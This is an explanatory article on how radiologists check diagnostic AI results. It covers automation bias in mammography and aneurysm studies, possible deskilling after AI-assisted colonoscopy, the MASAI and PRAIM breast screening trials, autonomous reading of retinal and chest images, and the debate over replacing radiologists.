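If the AI outlines a bleed and the radiologist disagrees but leaves the outline in the PACS, the next doctor to open the scan sees it beside a report that describes no bleed. The AIRA profile lets radiologists accept, modify or reject each result, add one that the AI missed, or record that they could not assess a result. The PACS then stores a corrected version with only the confirmed findings and hides the original from normal view, though authorised staff can still retrieve it to investigate the error.

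IHE allows an assessor to accept or reject a screenshot or PDF only as a whole. If a screenshot shows three nodules and one is false, the radiologist has to keep the false nodule or discard the two real ones.

The profile covers only results in DICOM format. If other software has already copied the finding into the electronic health record or sent it to a phone, hiding the original in the PACS won't withdraw the copy. A hospital that releases results early therefore needs a way to send corrections to everyone who received them.

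### When the AI and the report disagree

In ordinary practice, the radiologist sees both the images and the AI's result and settles any disagreement in the signed report. The treating doctor reads that report, which may not mention that the AI gave a different answer. It can also be wrong, as it was in three cases in the study of head injuries.

A hospital has to record clinicians' disagreements with the AI to learn from them. In Montreal, a clinician who gives an AI report a negative rating must choose a reason from a fixed list. The negative ratings included 41 for a missed finding that mattered clinically, 33 for a disputed measurement and 24 for unclear or wordy text. Clinicians left about 3,600 reports unrated, and a missing rating could mean that the clinician agreed with the AI or never opened its report.

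The same uncertainty can affect formal statistics. For performance monitoring, IHE asks assessors to document every incorrect result, and the rest can automatically count as accepted. That is reasonable if someone has examined every result. Otherwise, unread results count as agreement and make the tool look better than it is.

Software can also compare the AI's answer with the report. Kadoury and colleagues tested a system that writes a second heart ultrasound report, keeps it apart from the signed one and looks for differences that could affect care. This can find disagreements that nobody chose to report, but the timing of the comparison matters. The American College of Radiology registry described in *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) accepts only final reports. If the AI detects a bleed that a resident misses overnight, and a senior radiologist corrects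 the report in the morning, the final report agrees with the AI and the comparison doesn't show the resident's miss.

Someone other than the original radiologist should review disagreements that could change treatment. IHE requires one assessor to be responsible for each assessment but does not specify how to resolve conflicts between assessments, so the hospital has to name the person who decides. A senior radiologist in the relevant specialty is an obvious choice. That person also needs to see patterns across cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of discrepancies and changes in alert rates as warning signs, but cautions that totals can hide errors that matter to patients.

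Incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan, are particularly easy to lose. By one definition, the liver-fat software found moderate to severe fatty liver in about 63 of the 991 scans (6.4%). If the lost results were typical, about 13 of those 63 never reached the radiologist. The others entered the report only if the radiologist chose to insert the liver and spleen density measurements. A surgeon who ordered the scan for another reason might not recognise those numbers as a sign of liver disease.

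Even when a finding is clear, nobody may follow it up if everyone expects someone else to. The emergency doctor who ordered the scan may never see the patient again, and the family doctor may not receive the report. The radiologist can reduce the risk by stating the finding in words and recommending a specific follow-up. The hospital also has to decide who will tell the patient and who will check that the follow-up took place, preferably before it starts using a tool that looks for diseases the scan wasn't ordered to find.

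## How often do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of the AI's mistakes, but experiments suggest that they get these cases right less often than they would without seeing the AI's answer. In one recent test, experienced readers found 71% of a group of breast cancers when working alone, but 39% when using an AI tool that had missed those cancers.

This is automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the opposite error, rejecting a machine's answer when it is right, algorithmic aversion. If the bleeding-detection tool correctly outlines a thin bleed on the 74-year-old woman's head CT, but the radiologist dismisses it as calcium because he has seen so many false alarms, she is no better off than if the tool had missed the bleed.

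### How researchers measure it

Researchers collect images for which they know the right answer, often from a biopsy or years of follow-up. They choose some that the AI got right and some that it got wrong, or they make up wrong AI answers themselves. Clinicians then read each image without AI and again with it, often several weeks later so that they forget the image.

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong AI advice by how far clinicians' accuracy falls below its unaided level, and the benefit from correct advice by how far it rises above that level. Without the unaided reading, they can't tell whether a clinician who made the same mistake as the AI followed its advice or would have made the mistake alone.

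Some researchers also compare the clinician's wrong answer with the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This criterion excludes unrelated mistakes, but a resident could still have reached the same wrong answer independently.

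### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In the best-known early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

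| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman.

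The results in the middle column include some cases of the opposite error. The AI suggested the correct category for these mammograms, but all three groups of radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time.

The percentages compare how the radiologists did with good advice and with bad advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, part of the gap would have appeared without any AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

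People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of its label. A colleague's opinion could therefore sway a second reader much as an AI result could.

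### When a real tool misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial tool. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool, which marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases, marked a region in 14 healthy women, and been right about the other 32.

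For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They had found most of these cancers without AI, so the difficulty of the images doesn't fully explain the drop. Everyone read without AI first, so the second reading could have differed for other reasons, but seeing a case twice would more likely help than hurt.

Cameras tracked where the readers looked. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This fits the idea that readers search less actively when the tool marks nothing, but a difference of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

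The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy women with AI, up from 21% without it, even though the tool had falsely marked something in every one of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, with three marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled this woman for more tests without AI, and two did with it. Perhaps they took the low scores as reassurance.

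False alarms did more harm in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers searched 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. The table compares the results of both experiments.

| Source | Readers | AI's mistake | Right without AI | Right with AI |
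|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Experienced | Missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | Experienced | Marked a healthy breast | 21% | 39% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Inexperienced | Marked a normal artery | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| The same | Moderately experienced | Marked a normal artery | 60.0% | 46.7% |
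| The same | Very experienced | Marked a normal artery | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The aneurysm figures come from only 30 readings in each group, but the two experiments together suggest that experience protects readers better against false marks than against missing ones. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer there is no mark to check, so the reader has to keep searching as they would without the tool.

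### Why other experiments look better

Several recent studies found that AI helped. Their findings differ from those of Taib and colleagues mostly because Taib and colleagues reported the cases the AI got wrong separately. An average over all cases can rise even if readers do worse on every case the AI gets wrong.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants judged X-rays, then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap (a coloured overlay of the regions that influenced it), and could change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be wrong on more than 57% of images to make the students less accurate overall. That threshold is based on averages across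 all images, however, and the students became 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease.

How much AI helps also depends on the radiologist's expertise. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Specialists have less to gain from a good tool because they would find most of the cancers without it.

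EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that five radiologists were no more accurate overall when they read chest X-rays with AI systems. Some pairings of radiologist and system did worse on lung nodules and fluid around the lungs because false alarms increased. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident, so clinicians' own impressions are a poor test of whether a tool is helping them.

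### What a second check is worth

Suppose 50 women have breast cancer. The AI misses five of the cancers, and a reader working alone misses 10% of cancers. The number that both miss is:

$$\text{missed by both} = \text{missed by the AI} \times \text{share of those that the reader overlooks}$$

If the reader's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the reader overlooks 10% of the five cancers the AI missed, or 0.5 on average. If the reader overlooks 60% of them, both miss three. The reader is equally skilled in both cases, but misses six times as many of these cancers in the second because the reader's mistakes are no longer independent of the AI's.

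Even when readers never see the AI's answer, their errors are not fully independent of the AI's, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. In Taib's experiment, readers working alone missed about 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. Applying the experiment's figures to the example separates the effect of difficult images from the effect of seeing the AI's answer.

| Situation | Share of the AI's misses that the reader overlooks | Missed by both, out of 50 |
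|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 0.5 |
| Same cancers are hard for both | 29% | about 1.5 |
| Same cancers are hard, and the reader sees the AI's answer | 61% | about 3 |

Unaided readers' mistakes also overlapped with the software's in the Geneva study of head CTs. Residents missed 12 bleeds, and the software found six of them. Given its overall sensitivity, it should have found about ten if its mistakes were independent of the residents'. The numbers are small, but a hospital would be unwise to estimate how often a reader and the software will both miss a bleed by multiplying their error rates.

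The biased reader in the example may still do better with AI than without it. Alone, the reader would miss five of the 50 cancers. With AI, the reader misses three of the five cancers that the tool missed, and would miss no others if they accepted all 45 correct marks. If the reader wrongly rejected two of those marks, the total would be five, the same as without AI. A hospital therefore has to measure both how often readers miss the cancers that the tool missed and how often they reject its correct marks.

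### How far the laboratory is from practice

Wrong answers are much more common in these experiments than they should be in a working service. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and the tool was wrong in 47% of the cases in Taib's. Researchers raise the error rate on purpose, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to collect enough mistakes.

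One trial with realistic mistakes found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung disease from tissue samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists lost accuracy in 32 readings (0.6%), and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. If all 12 were among the 120 mistakes, as the definition implies, about one in ten wrong answers caused this kind of harm.

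That rate is encouraging, but it would be risky to assume that radiologists resist AI mistakes as well as pathologists do. Searching a mammogram for a small cancer is a different task from choosing a diagnosis for a sample.

Cancer is also far more common in the test sets than in routine screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has it. Two thirds of the women in Taib's set had cancer, as did half of those in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Readers who keep finding cancers may search harder than they would in an ordinary session, which would make laboratory results too optimistic.

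Other differences point the opposite way. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's readers had little experience of working with AI. With more experience, they might learn which mistakes the tool tends to make, but they might also come to trust it more, since a tool that is nearly always right gives them few chances to practise disagreeing. Large screening trials are a better guide to the overall effect on patients but show less about how readers respond to each mistake.

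### Checking a draft report

Research on AI-drafted reports has mostly measured the quality of the drafts, not how well radiologists correct them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They judged that findings were missing in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of human ones. A radiologist reviewing the AI's drafts would have to notice the missing findings.

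*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot that can test this more directly. Three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and the researchers had put one to three errors into half the drafts. This design lets researchers count how many errors remain in the final report, but three readers are too few to give a dependable rate for radiologists in general.

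Draft reports are probably harder to check than marks on an image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as the machine's answers became harder to verify, and a draft with 20 statements takes far more work to verify than one outlined bleed. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent text sounds more certain than it should, although the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

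### Which remedies work

Reading the images before opening the AI's result is the safeguard with the clearest rationale, because the AI can't have influenced a finding that the radiologist has already written down. Pesapane recommends it as the cheapest protection available. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a workflow that also records the radiologist's first impression.

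There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read 112 breast examinations without AI and then reconsidered them with it. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings, and their sensitivity for suspicious breasts rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, judged against an expert panel instead of biopsies. All ten read without AI first, so the study cannot show whether that order is better than seeing the AI's output from the start.

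Participants in the X-ray experiment also answered before they saw the AI, and they still became less accurate when it was wrong. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning it. A hospital could require radiologists to give a reason before they withdraw a finding they made without AI. In the worked example, a reader who kept every such finding would reduce the number of cancers missed by both the reader and the AI from three to about 1.5.

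Three of the five radiologists in the chest X-ray study read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI, but a full unaided reading first would probably use up that saving. A triage tool's answer also can't be hidden completely if the tool has moved the flagged scan to the top of the list. The order of reading may matter in court too, since AJMC (2026) reports that mock jurors favoured the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read than after a single read.

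Confidence scores are less promising for catching disease that the AI misses. Taib's readers could see a score beside each mark, but the AI did not mark cancers that scored below 10, so readers saw no score for them. A lower threshold would add marks and might slow reading, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Pesapane also warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, so readers need to know what the score measures.

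The AI's marks on an image can help when they are correct. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study of screening mammography, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent longer on suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the cancer is in a marked area, but it would make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

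Explanations do little to protect clinicians from an AI model's wrong answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment with a deliberately biased AI model. Clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw only the model's predictions and to 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A heatmap can show which parts of an image the model relied on, but not whether those parts support its prediction.

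Many researchers recommend training, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Very experienced readers resisted the AI's false aneurysm marks, which suggests that knowledge of normal anatomy helps. Taib's readers were also knowledgeable but still missed cancers that the AI had missed. Practice with cases their own tool had missed would probably help them more than a course on how AI works, but this needs to be tested in a trial.

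Dratsch told the radiology society RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But accountability doesn't give radiologists enough time to search an image properly. Limiting their workload might, though the evidence for this is also indirect. An editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope argues that time pressure is likely to make automation bias worse, and Taib's read times show one way this could happen. Reading 100 mammograms with four or more marks each would take about 15 minutes longer than reading 100 without marks, and a reader with a fixed session would have to make up that time within it.

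### Does using AI weaken clinicians' own skill?

Automation bias affects readings made with AI. Clinicians who use AI regularly may also become worse at working without it, which would make them less able to catch the AI's mistakes and less prepared for an outage.

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used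 to the tool.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). It fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

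The most serious objection is that the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment did not capture. The study had no comparison centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

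The results with AI switched on also make the cause uncertain. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. They could have lost skill that the software only partly made up for. A change in patients or pace could explain the lower rate equally well, because it would reduce detection both with and without AI.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the camera. A shorter inspection can lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. Advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer risk, hardly changed in number per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

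*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, discusses a longer study with a different result. Over three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre, Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, whereas in Poland the two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Okumura's team included developers of the software and studied no beginners, so this study does not settle the question either. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

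In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and that this is unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed to work without the tool. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not prove one, which fairly describes what their data can support. It is even less clear whether AI weakens the skills of radiologists, who read stored images instead of steering a camera.

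Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. A radiology department could do much of this with old scans whose outcomes it already knows, so no current patient would lose the benefit of the AI.

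## When can the human reading be reduced or removed?

Clinicians sometimes accept an AI tool's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right, so a human reading doesn't automatically make a scan safer. It also takes up the time of radiologists, who are in short supply. Several breast screening programmes have tested having people do less of the reading. The results support removing one of two readers much more strongly than removing the only reader.

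### How much reading each arrangement keeps

Most of the evidence comes from European breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, several radiologists discuss the case in a consensus conference. A programme like this can cut up to half of the initial readings and still have someone look at every image.

| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 women | Errors left without a human check |
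|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra reader, after two radiologists | 200 | Cancers that both radiologists and the AI miss |
| AI beside two radiologists as they read | 200 | The same, plus cancers that the radiologists overlook because the AI did not mark them |
| AI decides which scans get two readers | About 112 | Cancers in low-risk scans that the only reader misses |
| AI replaces the second radiologist | 100 | Cancers that the AI and the only reader both miss |
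| AI clears normal scans | About 87 | All cancers and unsuitable images among the scans that the AI clears |
| Autonomous reading | 0 | All the AI's mistakes, although a specialist may later discover a false alarm |

The figure of 112 comes from the workload in MASAI, and the figure of 87 comes from the share of scans that the AI called normal in PRAIM. These are the two largest studies discussed here. Neither figure includes consensus conferences, and the 87 assumes that two radiologists still read every scan the AI does not call normal.

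An AI "second reader" is an additional check for a radiologist who works alone, but in a double-reading programme it usually takes a radiologist's place. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a trial of this replacement with 700,000 women at 30 sites. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, had promising results. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests.

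If one radiologist still reads every scan, they can notice a badly positioned breast or images that do not match the woman's earlier mammograms. If AI clears a scan without a radiologist reading it, only the radiographer and the software's own input checks can catch such errors.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the best evidence that AI can safely reduce human reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists four sites, all in southwest Sweden.

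The AI product, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help find suspicious areas. Reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that about 88% of the women had a single reader.

*Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the trial's three analyses. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

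A higher detection rate can be misleading because screening also finds some cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, are a better measure of what screening missed. Some are fast-growing cancers that were not visible at screening, but a method that misses more cancers should be followed by more interval cancers.

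*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening counted as no worse if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20, a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly.

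Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An 18% increase would mean about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. Screening with AI did find a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it.

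The breast radiologist interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### PRAIM: AI in ordinary practice

PRAIM covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. A woman was in the AI group if at least one radiologist used this software to read her scan.

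The software labelled 57% of all examinations "normal". It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans harmless, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
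|---|---|---|
| How women entered the AI group | At random | By the radiologists' choice of software |
| Fewest radiologists who read any scan | One | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | 57% lower, in a simulation |
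| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | Left to later follow-up |

PRAIM's results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software for scans labelled "normal", then switched to other software for the rest, so the AI and control groups differed. Before the adjustment, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000) than the control group (38.4 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Vara also employed some of the paper's authors.

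More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Some of the in situ growths would never have become dangerous, so it is unclear how much of the increase helped the women.

### Why neither study shows that a reader is unnecessary

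Every woman in both studies had at least one radiologist read her scan, so the results describe AI and people working together.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the scans that the AI labelled "normal" unread. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But the simulation could identify a cancer the AI had missed only if a radiologist had found it. If the radiologists missed it too, the "normal" label would seem correct until the woman fell ill, and PRAIM had no results on these interval cancers when the paper appeared.

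Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans labelled "normal", or about one in 5,800. The rate was one in 7,700 in the AI group and one in 4,300 in the control group. The AI group's rate may be lower because radiologists searched less carefully after seeing the label, although the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways. With AI, they spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. If they did search less carefully, the AI group's figure understates how many cancers the software missed.

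The risk also grows as the AI clears more scans. The 45 cancers were 1.6% of all those found in PRAIM. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations made with tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast. If radiologists had read only the scans the AI rated high-risk, their reading would have fallen by about 70%, but they would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

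A new software version may not reduce the most important errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography model whose top score is 10. The newer version gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. The update therefore improved the model's agreement with radiologists but not its detection of cancers they had missed.

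European regulation has nevertheless moved ahead of this evidence. In September 2026, Vara received certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. At least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram. Vara (2026) claims that no other breast AI anywhere has this permission. PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI* cites PRAIM as evidence for the product, but PRAIM only simulated reporting without a radiologist.

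The product has some protection against gradual failure. PharmaShots reports that Vara monitors the software and the mammography machines at each site, and that radiologists go back to reading every scan if the results cross preset limits. Countries also have to decide whether their screening guidelines allow this use.

### Retinal screening without a physician's reading

Autonomous reading has a longer history in screening for diabetic retinopathy, with tools such as LumineticsCore. No physician reads the photographs before the patient gets a result, but a person still operates the camera.

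No physician reviews the software's output, but two checks on the input remain. The operator confirms who the patient is, photographs both eyes and can retake a poor image while the patient is still there. The software then rejects photographs it can't grade, and those patients can see an eye specialist.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which an autonomous system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had disease that needed a referral, the system would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people unnecessarily.

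Thirteen misses are easier to accept here than in an emergency department because diabetic retinopathy usually develops slowly and patients return for regular screening, so a later photograph may reveal a missed case. A specialist examines the people who receive a false alarm. The alternative may also be worse, as with the ten-week waits in Thailand. A miss is still dangerous for someone whose disease is already advanced.

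The system also looks only for diabetic damage, so it would not report signs of another eye disease that a physician might notice in the photograph.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, so a "normal" result rules out far more than a negative retinal screen does. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, found no agreed definition of normal. In some studies, only a chest without long-standing changes counts as normal, while in others minor findings that need no treatment are also allowed. One product could therefore classify an X-ray as normal when another would not.

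Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI detected more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. To reach that level, developers had to set the software so cautiously that it cleared only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays. The table shows the effect on 1,000 X-rays if 100 are abnormal and the software detects 99% of those. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of X-rays that are abnormal, which includes the 10% used here.

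| | AI clears 28% of normal X-rays | AI clears 67% of normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that nobody reads | 253 | 604 |
| Abnormal X-rays among them | 1 | 1 |
| X-rays left for radiologists | 747 | 396 |

At this rate, a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would miss about 100 abnormal ones. Radiologists also miss findings, so the number alone does not show that the AI is less safe. But the sensitivity figures count every abnormality equally, and the missed X-rays could show mostly old scars or include several early lung cancers. Without a breakdown by seriousness, a hospital cannot tell whether 100 missed X-rays is acceptable.

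A patient can also be ill despite a normal X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray. A radiologist who reads about these symptoms in the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image has no information about them. The referring doctor would therefore have to know that the software's report didn't take the symptoms into account.

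There may be no later check either. People with diabetes return for another retinal photograph, but a patient with a cough might not have a second chest X-ray until the illness is much worse. The software's certification adds little reassurance about this. The company Oxipit received Europe's first certificate for autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, but UK rules still require a human to sign the report.

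### The argument over replacing radiologists

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, told a panel that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. He expected "major savings" and better access to screening.

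Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) also quotes Katz as saying that AI is "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancer. Radiology Business attributes those words to another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester hospital network. Lubarsky said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI was wrong about three times in 10,000.

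That figure is hard to interpret without details of the follow-up. In MASAI, about 18 per 10,000 women had interval cancers after double reading, so Lubarsky's figure may cover a shorter period or a group with less cancer. The proposal also goes further than MASAI. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so removing that radiologist would leave no human reader for women whose scans the AI considered normal.

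Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. He cited no data, and neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested AI-only reading, so his prediction and Katz's confidence are both unproven.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, also disputes the savings. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference, he says that radiologists' labour is less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would barely affect its projected deficit of $1.2 billion. He also thinks the technology is not ready. His budget argument is persuasive for Los Angeles, but it leaves Katz's point about access unanswered.

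Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compared radiologists with airline pilots in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). He said planes can fly almost autonomously, but he would still choose one with two pilots. The comparison assumes that the person would step in when the machine fails, but automation bias makes that less certain.

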